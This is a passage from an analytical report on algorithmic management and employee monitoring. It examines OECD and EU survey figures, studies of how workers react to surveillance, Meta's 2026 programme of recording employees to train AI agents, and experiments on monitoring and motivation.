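Managers may have more or less say at each step. The software might only display the 11 minutes. It might also send the manager an alert, recommend simpler claims, or reassign the claims unless the manager objects. If it reassigns them without asking, the decision was effectively made when somebody chose nine minutes as the target. According to *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, most current systems assist managers and do not fully automate their decisions. That is somewhat reassuring, but a manager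 with forty recommendations to approve in a morning may well approve them all without checking each one.

### One measure, two uses

Suppose Marta, the hypothetical analyst, works in a team of eight whose average after-hours collaboration rises from one hour a week to three.

Her manager brings this up at the next team meeting and asks what has changed. The team explains that a new client in California sends its questions at the end of its working day. The manager arranges for one person to cover each evening and start late the next morning, and two months later she checks whether the average has come down. She doesn't need individual figures, because the average is enough to show that something has changed and her staff can explain the cause.

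Another manager might obtain each person's figure and treat evening messages as a sign of commitment. Marta's colleague Tom sends a dozen one-line emails every weekday evening, spaced out while he watches television. At five minutes per email, the software credits him with five hours a week, though the emails take him about one. Marta is credited with only an hour and a half, because the software missed the three hours she spent on a report on Saturday. If the manager gives Tom the better appraisal, he rewards the person who did less. A third manager could use the same figure to mark Tom down for failing to finish his work during the day.

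Automating the second manager's reading would make it worse. If a rule cuts the bonus of whoever falls in the bottom tenth for evening activity, somebody will always lose money, however hard everyone works. Nobody would ask Marta about her Saturday before cutting her bonus, and she might not know which figure had caused the cut.

### What managers report

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the largest international survey of employers on this subject. A mid-level manager answered for each of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The table gives the OECD's figures for the percentage of managers who said their firm had at least one tool of each type.

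| | Any of the 15 tools | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | about 90 | about 90 | about 90 |
| Four European countries (average) | 79 | 69 | 67 | 35 |
| Japan | 40 | 25 | 32 | 11 |

The first column, which people usually quote, is a poor measure of surveillance because its 79 percent for European firms includes those that only use software to draw up rotas. The monitoring column is a better measure, at 67 percent, ranging from 64 percent in Germany to 71 percent in France. But it still includes firms that record only working hours or whether people have completed their tasks. European firms were less likely to track location, health, or what people say in calls and emails.

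The gap is widest for monitoring communications. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* reports that 55 percent of American firms surveyed monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6 percent in Europe and 8 percent in Japan. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and campaigns for stricter rules, but the figures come from the survey.

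American firms also use more of the tools at once. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 percent of American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 types, while European firms most often had between three and five. The American figure is about 90 percent for every type, which is a little suspicious. Perhaps large American firms buy software packages that include all the tools, or perhaps some managers ticked every box.

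Across all six countries, fewer managers reported tools for penalizing poor performance (14 percent) than for rewarding good performance (23 percent).

### What workers report

The AIM-WORK survey, which asked workers, gives a different picture. Between October 2024 and January 2025, interviewers for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre phoned randomly generated mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries and reached 70,316 people of working age. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) reports the results. Its main figures exclude the self-employed.

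The most common kinds of monitoring are also the oldest. Some 37 percent of workers said their employer digitally monitored their hours, and 36 percent said it tracked their entry, exit or movements, for instance with swipe cards. The kinds that produce data on office work were much rarer:

- 14 percent reported monitoring of their internet use
- 12 percent reported monitoring of calls or emails
- 11 percent reported monitoring of keystrokes, screens or documents
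- 7 percent reported monitoring of their social media profiles or other public activity online

Countries differed a good deal. Monitoring of computer use ranged from 4 percent of workers in Hungary to 20 percent in Malta and Luxembourg.

The survey had separate questions about management tasks that automatic systems perform with little or no human input. These systems set shifts or working hours for 24 percent of workers and assigned tasks to 21 percent. They awarded points or prizes to 13 percent and ranked 12 percent against their colleagues. Seven percent said their shifts could be cancelled automatically if their rating fell too low.

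Few people experience all of this together. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a Joint Research Centre brief, groups workers by the combination they reported. About 2 percent had every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management. About 9 percent had both monitoring of their computer activity and automated evaluation, a combination typical of offices. A third used digital tools at work but reported neither monitoring nor algorithmic management.

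### The 75 percent figure

A much higher number circulated in early 2026. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reported that 78 percent of respondents to a new survey experienced constant time tracking, while 67 percent reported monitoring of their communications and 53 percent monitoring of their screens. CEC European Managers repeated the results in *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) as evidence of how digital systems shape "working life across Europe", and added that observation had become routine for many employees.

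For the survey, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority questioned 3,830 people in 15 EU countries who find and do their work through online platforms, including freelance programmers, translators and teachers. According to Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*, representative surveys put all platform work, including delivery and driving, at 2 to 5 percent of EU employment. The researchers used a convenience sample, meaning that they did not select respondents at random, because other surveys had already estimated the number of platform workers and they wanted enough respondents to compare working conditions. The 78 percent may therefore not hold even for online platform workers as a whole, and it cannot be used as an estimate for office staff. AIM-WORK's figure for time monitoring among EU employees is less than half as high.

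The survey looks in detail at work where software does most of the managing. More than 40 percent of respondents worked under systems that issue warnings after substandard work. Between 20 and 27 percent, depending on the group, used platforms that immediately suspend or terminate accounts when performance falls below a threshold. Eurofound regards such platforms as a test case for ordinary employment, which is a reasonable concern but not a finding of the survey.

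### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is in ordinary European workplaces also vary widely. De Micheli and colleagues cite 42.3 percent of workers from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 51.3 percent from a Eurobarometer poll, and only 14.5 percent of firms from a 2024 survey of enterprises. The OECD's figure for firms in four European countries is more than five times that 14.5 percent. De Micheli and colleagues warn that the surveys differ in their respondents, topics and question wording.

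Much of the difference comes from counting "at least one" item on a long list. If each of 15 tools were present in only 10 percent of firms, and having one made a firm no more likely to have another, the share of firms with at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

This happens to match the OECD's European average. The calculation does not explain the OECD's result, because real firms tend to adopt several tools together, but it shows how a long list of practices can produce a high overall figure even when each practice is uncommon.

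The share of firms that use a measure can also overstate or understate the share of workers it affects. If a company with 1,000 employees tracks the vans of its 20 drivers, it counts as a firm that tracks location, although 98 percent of its staff are unaffected. But large companies adopt algorithmic management more often, according to De Micheli and colleagues, so the minority of firms that use it can employ a majority of workers.

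Estimates of how common algorithmic management is also depend on how it is defined. The OECD counts the collection of data about workers as algorithmic management even if no software processes the data, so an electronic time clock is enough. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues count monitoring separately because they object to putting a firm that only logs hours in the same category as one that combines intrusive surveillance with automated instructions and ratings. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) argue that researchers should also separate the monitoring of people's activity on computers from the tracking of their bodies and movements, because only the second is consistently associated with poorer working conditions.

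Finally, managers may not know about every system their company uses, and workers can report only the monitoring they know about. Only about half of AIM-WORK's respondents said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring practices, so the survey's figures may be too low. Workers may also suspect monitoring that isn't happening.

Contrary to what these differences might suggest, TUAC's figure for monitoring communications is lower than AIM-WORK's. TUAC's figure is 6 percent of firms in the four European countries, while in AIM-WORK 11 or 12 percent of workers in each of those countries said their employer monitored calls or emails. This may be partly because the OECD asked about the "content or tone" of communications, while a worker whose employer only counts calls could have said yes in AIM-WORK. Larger firms may also be more likely to monitor communications.

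AIM-WORK is the best available guide to European office work because it used a random sample and covered each practice separately. It suggests that employers monitor the computer use of roughly one worker in nine. But its list of practices did not include meeting transcripts or AI summaries, and the interviews ended in January 2025, so it cannot show how many managers now receive written accounts of what their staff say.

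### Whom employers monitor most closely

The kind of monitoring depends heavily on the job. In AIM-WORK, 60 percent of lorry drivers said their employer tracked their vehicle, compared with 8 percent of all workers. Among bank tellers and similar clerks, 28 percent said their employer monitored their computer use and 27 percent said it monitored their calls or emails. Both figures are more than double the average, though the survey included only 131 of these clerks. Monitoring of computer activity is most common in finance, public administration, information technology and professional services, and is somewhat more common among people who work from home. Physical tracking is more common among people who work nights, work long hours or earn low pay.

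In a US survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), most workers reported some electronic monitoring. Workers of all backgrounds and incomes experienced automated management and surveillance, but non-White workers reported more of it.

Employers use data about better-paid and lower-paid employees differently, although the better-paid are not necessarily less exposed to data collection, according to Abendroth, Schröder and Meyer (2026) in *The Social Structuring of Digital Monitoring*. They analysed a German survey that links employees' answers to information from their employers, and distinguished three levels of monitoring. At the most basic level, a system automatically stores data about the steps of someone's work. At the second, the employer uses the data to evaluate performance. At the third, the employee experiences the monitoring as constant surveillance.

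Employees with complex tasks and those in organisations that paid relatively high wages were less likely to report the second and third levels. Neither pattern appeared for storage alone. A well-paid engineer and a poorly paid clerk may therefore leave equally detailed records, but the clerk's manager is more likely to bring them up in an appraisal. Abendroth and colleagues suggest that resource-rich organisations can secure good work by paying for it. Complex work may also be harder to judge from stored data. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with a survey of this kind.

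De Micheli and colleagues report that highly educated, permanent and full-time staff are more likely to encounter algorithmic management. These employees tend to work where there is more software, so they encounter more of it, but that does not mean they are evaluated more harshly.

Complex work does not always protect people from close control. More than half of the software developers in Eurofound's platform survey were in the survey's most intensive category of control, which combines heavy surveillance with rankings, restricted choice of tasks and penalties. Platforms can break a complicated project into small pieces and check each one. Most of these developers are also self-employed contractors, who lack the standing of a permanent employee at a well-paying firm.

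### Managers' own doubts

Managers who use the tools mostly like them. In the OECD's survey, 60 percent said algorithmic management had improved their decisions, chiefly because it gave them more information and autonomy and let them decide faster. These are managers' opinions of their own decisions.

American managers commonly believed that the tools made decisions less biased, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to think the tools had no effect on bias or increased it.

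Nearly two-thirds of the managers using the tools, whom the software is supposed to help, reported at least one problem with them. The most common, at 28 percent, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision turned out to be wrong. Twenty-seven percent said they could not easily follow the software's logic, and the same share said it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. Counting every manager who reported "at least one" problem inflates the total, just as "at least one" inflates the figures for adoption.

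The first two problems make each other worse. CEC European Managers, a federation of managers' organisations, says that managers cannot delegate responsibility to an algorithm. But a manager who doesn't understand why the software gave someone a low score can't defend the score to that person or confidently overrule it, even though she may be answerable for the decision.

Concerns were most widespread in the United States, where firms also had the most tools. In every country, managers at firms without any tools most often gave cost as the reason for not having them. Staff resistance was the second most common reason everywhere except the United States, where managers cited a lack of skills more often.

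Nearly 90 percent of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The survey did not establish how well these safeguards work. Almost two-thirds said their firm consulted workers or their representatives about the tools, but according to TUAC, firms mainly consulted managers.

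## How employees judge being monitored

Employees object to some kinds of monitoring more than others, though some managers cite staff resistance as a reason to do without management software. Someone who shares her calendar with the whole company may be furious to learn that software logs her keystrokes. Her reaction depends on what the employer records, who can see the records, what they are for, whether anyone has explained the monitoring to her, and whether she can refuse.

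All five features came up in 2026 at Meta. In April it announced that it would train AI on recordings of how its US employees used their work computers. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended it in June, after an engineer found that staff throughout the company could open some of the recorded data. Journalists documented the dispute unusually well, but too much happened at once to separate the effect of each feature, which takes surveys and experiments.

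### What the employer records

People usually decide what to disclose by thinking about who will read it. Marta, the hypothetical analyst, might write only "busy" in her calendar, which her colleagues can open, but tell a friend in a chat that she has a job interview. Keystroke logging takes this decision away from her, because it records even the angry sentence she deleted before sending an email, and possibly her bank password. Cameras and location trackers leave her even less choice, because she can't hide where she is.

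By this reasoning, employees should mind calendar statistics least, the content of their messages more, and keystrokes, cameras and location most. This is only a rough guide, since a calendar entry for an appointment at a cancer clinic reveals more about an employee than a week of mouse movements does.

Meta's programme, the Model Capability Initiative, collected several of these kinds of data. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, including in Gmail. A Reuters story reprinted in Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026) reported that the programme drew on more than 200 apps and websites. The software also captured the contents of emails and direct messages that colleagues sent to US employees, even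 if the sender worked abroad.

Meta employees worried that the software would also collect private information, including passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). When employees asked about private data in Gmail, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't help with private matters that arise through work, such as a visa application that the employer sponsors.

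Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold said the tool focused on how people interact with computers and not on the content of their screens. A snapshot of someone using a dropdown menu also includes the document behind the menu, although his statement may well describe what Meta wanted from the data.

One employee used Anthropic's AI model Claude to analyse the tool's log files. She concluded that Meta had attached the tool to its existing data security software, which gave the tool access to code changes, web addresses, copied text, and the times each computer went to sleep and woke up. Colleagues replicated her analysis. Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the specific claims. The employee worried more about how the data could be combined. The time a laptop wakes up reveals little by itself, but together with the pages its owner visited, the text she copied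 and the messages she wrote, it could support what the employee called a complete model of how someone does her job.

Some complaints had nothing to do with privacy. The software drained laptop batteries and used so much data that some people working from home went through a month's internet allowance within days. Employees could resent paying for that data even if they didn't care who saw their clicks.

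### Who can see the data

Marta's record shows 13 hours in meetings, including an hour for one she skipped. The error does no harm while only she can see the figure, but once her manager can see it too, she has to worry about how it looks and whether she will get a chance to correct it. Psychologists call this evaluation anxiety.

The best evidence on this point comes from *Who's watching you?* (Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, 2025), in which 886 people imagined working with software that monitored their behaviour and helped with their tasks. In some scenarios only the employee could see and use the data, and in others the manager could. The scenarios also varied in how much work the software saved, how good the employee's relationship with the manager was, whether the manager focused on tasks or on relationships, and whether a works council (a body of elected staff representatives, common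 in Germany) supported the employee.

When managers had access, participants felt a greater invasion of privacy and more evaluation anxiety, and were less willing to accept the software. They also reported more "need thwarting", a term from self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel that they act by choice, are competent, and belong. A manager who can look at any hour of someone's work could threaten all three needs.

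Contrary to Wolff and colleagues' expectations, a good relationship with the manager, a considerate leadership style and a supportive works council did not soften these reactions, even when the software offered benefits. This seems to count against Mayer and colleagues' theory of trust, in which a manager's goodwill should make an employee more willing to be vulnerable. But participants only read about a good manager, which may affect them less than years of good treatment by a real one, so it is too early to reject the theory.

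Participants who strongly believed that companies should be transparent with data minded managers' access less. But people bring this attitude with them, and an employer cannot create it by changing the software.

The study has two other limits. Participants predicted how they would feel about imaginary software, and people may get used to a real system or come to dislike it more. The scenarios also varied who could see the data and who could use them at the same time, so the results don't separate discomfort at being seen from fear of what a manager will do. Still, the comparison is close to a choice employers face between giving employees a private report, such as the one in Viva Insights, and giving managers figures on each employee. It provides less guidance on team averages, which fall between the two.

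Outside an experiment, employees have to take their employer's word for who has access to their data. In early June 2026, Meta told its staff that strict controls limited the raw data to a few engineers, according to heise's *After protests*. On 18 June, the company discovered that this was not true of all the data. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* that, according to an engineer, anyone inside Meta had been able to open databases of data the tracking tool had collected. An internal document listed full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations and performance data among the affected records.

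Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, said the company had dealt with the problem within four hours. But the first fix did not last, and Meta had to restrict access further. It halted the programme on 22 June, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, which leaves open the possibility that someone had.

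An employee could believe that Meta had made its promise sincerely and still trust the company less after the data was exposed. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the exposure cast doubt on Meta's ability to protect the data, whatever employees thought of its benevolence.

### What the data are for

The stated purpose of monitoring gives employees a clue about what management thinks of them. If an employer installs a time clock to catch people leaving early, employees may reasonably conclude that the employer doesn't trust them. They may welcome the same clock if it ensures they are credited for overtime. Researchers call monitoring developmental when employees perceive it as helping them improve, and controlling when they perceive it as enforcing effort or rules. Ravid and colleagues add two more categories, administrative monitoring and monitoring with no clear purpose.

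The time clock example comes from Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), who tested the idea in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*. They analysed 391 questionnaires (365 according to their abstract) from blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in south-west Germany. The workers ticked which of 15 kinds of monitoring their employer used, such as tracking work speed, and reported nearly six on average. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the data collection fostered their development and that it increased performance and time pressure.

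Workers' stress was about 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale for each additional kind of monitoring their organisation used, but their job satisfaction and engagement were not lower. Siegel and colleagues then checked whether the perceived purpose of the monitoring changed these relationships. They expected the relationships to be worse when the purpose seemed controlling and milder when it seemed developmental.

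They found almost no support for this. A controlling purpose made no clear difference to how monitoring related to stress, satisfaction or engagement. In comparisons between organisations, monitoring had a more negative relationship with satisfaction and engagement where workers saw it as more developmental, the opposite of the prediction. Among workers in the same organisation, a developmental purpose went with a more favourable relationship between monitoring and engagement, but the effect was tiny.

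Perceived purpose was still clearly related to workers' well-being. Within organisations, seeing the monitoring as controlling correlated at 0.40 with stress and −0.36 with satisfaction, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For the number of monitoring practices, the correlations were only 0.13 and −0.16. Workers' well-being was therefore more closely related to how they interpreted the monitoring than to how much of it they reported. But this doesn't establish that the interpretation caused the stress, because workers who are already exhausted and fed up with their employer may well interpret its monitoring more negatively.

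The study also suggests that monitoring can be both developmental and controlling. In organisations where workers saw more of one purpose, they also tended to see more of the other (the correlation was 0.51). Perhaps employers who use monitoring data a lot use it for both. If so, workers may still feel controlled after a manager starts coaching them with their call statistics.

Siegel and colleagues found their results puzzling, because earlier research had found that the purpose of monitoring matters. They suggest that German law may protect workers well enough to make an employer's motives less important, but the study didn't test this. The study covered only 29 organisations, so comparisons between them are imprecise. Workers at industrial sites may also react differently from office staff whose employer analyses their messages.

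Meta's stated purpose was to build AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, which is neither a developmental nor a controlling use of monitoring. A spokesman said that this requires "real examples of how people actually use" computers. An internal announcement said that Meta's models were good at research and coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The company promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

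If employees believed that promise, it should have relieved their anxiety about being evaluated, but the stated purpose of the recordings gave them another worry. In a memo, Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Some employees feared that they were helping to build their own replacements. Carolan (2026) writes that Meta also hoped to sell such agents to other employers, so the recordings could affect jobs elsewhere.

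Meta's programme also doesn't fit the earlier definition of workplace surveillance well, because the company said it was collecting the data to train software, not to influence or manage the people it recorded. Employees still objected, so people evidently have reasons to mind being recorded that have little to do with being managed.

### When the purpose changes

Employees who accept one use of their data do not necessarily accept every later use. Function creep, the use of data for purposes beyond the original one, is upsetting partly because it can affect data employees have already produced. Someone who learns in June that her employer has been analysing her messages cannot change what she wrote in April. Function creep also makes the employer's next explanation harder to believe, because the previous one turned out to be incomplete or temporary.

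Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, raised this objection to Meta's programme in a Reuters story carried by Allwork.Space. Employees wrote their chats to communicate at work, and Sardeli argued that feeding them into an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish data protection regulator that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's primary purpose. That statement describes Meta's aims, but it doesn't help a programmer in Dublin whose messages to California have ended up in the training data.

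Meta told employees that it would separate the data from information that identified them, so it could not look up or delete any one person's records. This should make it harder for a manager to use the recordings in an appraisal, but it also prevents employees who change their minds from withdrawing their data. The separation may also be incomplete, because emails usually contain names, such as in the greeting, which remain after the label linking a record to an employee is deleted.

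Nobody has reported that Meta used the recordings to judge individual employees. However, employees had only the company's promise that it would not do so later. The longer an employer keeps such data, the greater the number of future managers who must honor such a promise.

### Whether anyone explains it

When a manager gives no reason for a decision, employees are likely to come up with their own. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) tested how much this matters for monitoring, using 434 remote workers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. All began the job with software monitoring their activity. The researchers split them into a less productive and a more productive group, then randomly assigned the workers within each group to receive one of three messages. The table summarises the account of the experiment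 in Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, a news article from the University of California San Diego.

| Productivity so far | What the worker heard | Surveillance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | You need to improve, and to do so you must keep using the tool | Continues, with a reason |
| Low | You need to improve; you must keep using the tool | Continues, without a reason |
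| Low | You need to improve; you may turn the tool off | Optional |
| High | You did well, so you no longer have to use the tool | Ends, with a reason |
| High | You did well; you may work without the tool | Ends, without a reason |
| High | You did well; you must keep using the tool | Continues |

On average, surveillance had no significant effect on how much people produced. But low performers who had to keep the monitoring tool without being given a reason produced about 17 percent less than those who could turn it off. High performers who lost the tool without being given a reason also produced about 17 percent less than those who had to keep it.

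The monitored group did worse than the unmonitored group among low performers but better among high performers. Opposite effects like these can cancel out, so surveillance may have affected some employees even if the average effect is roughly zero.

Each 17 percent figure compares people who had to use the tool with people who didn't, so neither directly measures the effect of an explanation. Measuring that would require comparing groups under the same surveillance, such as low performers who kept the tool and were given a reason with those who kept it and were given none. Kala and Lyons still conclude that failing to explain the presence or removal of surveillance significantly reduced output.

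An unexplained order to stay under surveillance might understandably put off workers who have just heard that their work is poor. The high performers' reaction to the sudden removal of monitoring is more surprising. Some may have taken it as a sign that nobody cared any longer how well they worked. Freelancers may also value a record that proves they did the work, in case a client disputes the bill. Lyons gives a more general explanation, that workers want to understand how managers make decisions. The output figures are consistent with all three explanations.

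High performers did not treat working without the tool as a reward. They were no more satisfied with the job than before, and said they would rather have more money.

Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the differences between the groups are unlikely to come from managers choosing to monitor people they already distrusted. But the experiment measured output and satisfaction in a short job, not how trust changes over years. Everyone also started under surveillance, so the results concern keeping or removing it. Employees in an office that has never had monitoring might react differently to its introduction. Lyons suggests that companies would probably do better to invest in good managers than in monitoring software. That may be right, but the experiment varied a few sentences in a message and did not compare the returns on the two investments.

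An explanation can also fail. Meta gave its employees a clear and fairly specific reason for recording them, and many were angry because they understood it. The messages on Upwork linked a decision about a worker to her own performance, whereas Meta explained what the company needed and offered employees very little in return.

Meta first mentioned mouse movements, clicks and menus, and the full extent of what the tool collected became public only weeks later. When an employee asked what kind of privacy review the programme had gone through, Bosworth replied that it was "the usual kind". That answer was unlikely to reassure employees already worried about passwords and medical records.

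### Whether employees can refuse or pause

Employees probably find monitoring easier to bear when they have some control over it. Someone who can switch the software off before opening a bank statement, for example, doesn't have to wonder who will see it. Siegel and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments, one by Alge and one by Douthitt and Aiello, in which having a say in the monitoring, or control over it, reduced its negative effects. They doubt that the results apply to ordinary workplaces, because executives two or three levels above an employee may decide what to monitor, and new recruits join after that decision.

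They therefore looked at two more realistic ways for workers to have a say: supervisors who ask for their opinions, and works councils. Neither clearly changed the relationship between monitoring and stress, satisfaction or engagement. In Kala and Lyons's experiment, permission to work without the tool was associated with higher output among low performers, but with lower output among high performers when no reason was given for it. A right to refuse may well be worth having for its own sake, but these studies don't establish that it reliably makes people happier or more productive.

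Meta initially gave employees no way to opt out on a company laptop, as Bosworth confirmed when asked in April. In May, flyers appeared in meeting rooms, beside vending machines and in the toilets at several US offices. They called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and cited American workers' legal right to organise for better conditions, according to The Next Web (2026).

By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. If 8,000 people were a tenth of Meta's workforce, the signatories were roughly 2 percent of all employees, though a larger share of the US employees whom the programme recorded. The petition is evidence of strong feeling, but not of how widespread it was. Some signatories may have been protesting against the layoffs as much as the software, and some employees who hated the software may have been afraid to sign.

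Meta then allowed employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request a full exemption, though Kasriel did not explain in the memo how the company would decide, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Employees could apply if they handled sensitive material, had limited internet capacity at home or worked away from a power supply, heise reported. Kasriel also promised in the memo that the software would summarise activity instead of recording exactly what people typed.

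Pausing the monitoring works well for an employee who wants to look at a payslip, but less well for a conversation that unexpectedly turns private, because the employee has to think of it beforehand. Someone who objects to the whole programme would have to press the button sixteen times in an eight-hour day, if the software allows consecutive pauses, and might wonder whether anyone was counting them. Employees who opposed the programme said the pauses did not go far enough and demanded that Meta scrap it.

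The security failure stopped the recording before anyone could find out whether the pauses would have calmed people. In September 2026 the programme was still suspended and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, Business Standard reported. Meta said it had not cancelled the programme but that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained models on them. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a timeline dated 28 October, lists no later change.

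### Whether consent can be free when the employer asks

Making Meta's programme voluntary would remove the most obvious objection to it, but employees would still find it hard to refuse an employer they depend on for income and who decides on their pay, promotion and dismissal. According to an analysis published by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, the imbalance of power over workplace AI favours the employer. Any Meta employee who asked for an exemption in June did so just after the company had dismissed a tenth of its staff.

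Employees can feel pressure to share monitoring data even if nobody threatens them. Suppose an employer invites five people to share their activity scores with their manager and sincerely promises not to punish anyone who declines. Their scores are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If nobody shares, a manager with no other information will assume that each person scores about 70, the average. The two people above 70 can improve her opinion of them by sharing. Once they do, the average of the remaining three is 60, so the person with 70 gains by sharing, and then so does the person with 60. Only the lowest scorer is left, and the manager can guess that this person declined because of a low score.

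Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on employees knowing their own scores and on the manager drawing conclusions from silence, so in practice it may stop partway. It is also less of a danger where the employer doesn't use the data to assess anyone, as Meta promised. An employee there might instead worry about looking uncooperative on a project her chief executive cares about.

Employees accept their wages and hours from a more powerful employer too, and few people would conclude that no employment contract is valid. Consent to data collection differs because the employee knows much less about what she is agreeing to. If she agrees to work 40 hours a week, she can notice when it turns into 50. But she often can't tell what data the employer has collected, how long it will keep them or what later software will be able to infer from them.

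Employers can make it easier for employees to refuse monitoring by leaving the recording off until someone chooses to switch it on, letting people change their minds, asking for no reasons, and keeping the list of who has declined away from managers. Meta's exemptions in June did not meet at least one of these conditions, since employees had to apply for them. Whether a voluntary programme was really voluntary would depend on details like these, which Meta has not announced.

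Employees can also consent to monitoring collectively, through a works council. The council can refuse on everyone's behalf, so no single employee has to stand out, and in Germany it can block some monitoring systems. Its agreement therefore carries more weight than a form one employee signs alone, but employees may still dislike the result. Siegel and colleagues found that organisations with and without a works council used nearly the same number of monitoring practices (5.8 and 5.6 on average), and that workers with a council saw the monitoring as more controlling. Councils may tell workers about systems they would otherwise not have noticed, or workers may be more likely to set up a council where managers already control them closely.

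Even when an employee freely agrees to be monitored, that consent covers only that employee. If Marta agrees to let software record her screen, it will also record what Tom writes to her, and Tom may have refused. Meta's employees abroad were in Tom's position whenever they wrote to American colleagues. Meeting transcripts raise the same problem, because one participant can record everyone else.

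## How monitoring signals distrust, and whether it matters that software does the watching

Monitoring can affect how hard people work in two opposing ways. It makes slacking riskier because employees may be caught. But employees may also conclude that management doesn't trust them, and people who feel distrusted may stop doing more than they have to. This loss of effort depends on somebody having decided to monitor them, whereas the risk of being caught deters slacking just as well if a machine does everything. So if employees mainly resent a manager's suspicion, they should mind monitoring less when software is in charge.

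### Two predictions about effort

Agency theory is the branch of economics about a principal, such as an employer, who depends on the work of an agent, such as an employee, but can't fully observe it. In the theory's simplest form, employees slack whenever the benefit exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose an idle hour is worth €20 to someone who would lose a €200 bonus if her manager noticed. If the chance of being noticed is 5 percent, her expected loss is €10, and she idles. If it rises to 15 percent, her expected loss is €30, and she works. More monitoring should therefore produce more effort.

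This "rational cheater" model describes some people well. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested it in a field experiment that varied how closely a company monitored its call-centre employees. A significant fraction shirked more when monitoring fell, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change. Whether employees responded was related to how they thought the employer treated them in general, a factor the model does not include.

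The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that monitoring can also reduce effort. People do part of their work because they enjoy it or feel loyal to their employer, and monitoring may "crowd out" this motivation. An employee may feel that she no longer works by choice. She may also feel less trusted, because she takes the monitoring as a sign that her manager expects her to shirk. If monitoring reduces willing effort enough, the employer will get less work overall.

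Both theories can be right about different people in the same office, so the average effect of monitoring depends on how many employees fit each theory and how strongly they react.

### The hidden costs of control

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from a laboratory game. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired participants who played a worker with others who played an employer. The worker started with 120 points and the employer with none. The worker then gave up some number of points, x, and the employer received twice as many:

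worker's income = 120 − x

employer's income = 2x

The points a worker gave the employer represented effort, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker. Before the worker chose how many points to give, the employer could impose a minimum, at no cost, or leave the worker free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Workers stated how many points they would give with the minimum and without it.

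A selfish worker gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so if everyone were selfish, employers should always impose the minimum. The observed averages did not match this prediction.

| Minimum | Points given when free | Points given when controlled | Employer's income, worker free | Employer's income, worker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
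| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 34.8 | 50.8 |

Employers who imposed a minimum of 5 earned less than half as much as those who imposed none. A minimum of 10 also reduced employers' earnings, but a minimum of 20 increased them.

A mixture of two kinds of worker can produce this pattern. Suppose half the workers are selfish, and the other half would give 40 points when free but only 25 when controlled. Without control the average is 20. A minimum of 10 lowers it to 17.5, because the employer gains 10 points from each selfish worker and loses 15 from each willing one. A minimum of 20 raises the average to 22.5. In general, if a fraction s of workers are selfish, the minimum is m, and each willing worker gives d points less under control, then control pays when

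s × m > (1 − s) × d

as long as m is no higher than what the willing workers still give. If only 40 percent of workers were selfish, the minimum would have to exceed 22.5 points. A light form of control can therefore be the worst choice, because it offends willing workers and gets little out of the others.

When Kosfeld and Falk asked workers for their reactions, most of those who responded negatively said they saw the employer's decision as a signal of distrust. Another version of the game supports this. Workers gave considerably more when the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 than when an employer chose it. Their options were the same in both cases, so a loss of freedom can't explain the difference.

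"Control" in this game means a minimum requirement. Nobody observed the workers, so the control resembles a sales quota more than a keystroke logger. The workers also did no actual work, so the game leaves out how tedium makes people slack off and interest keeps them going.

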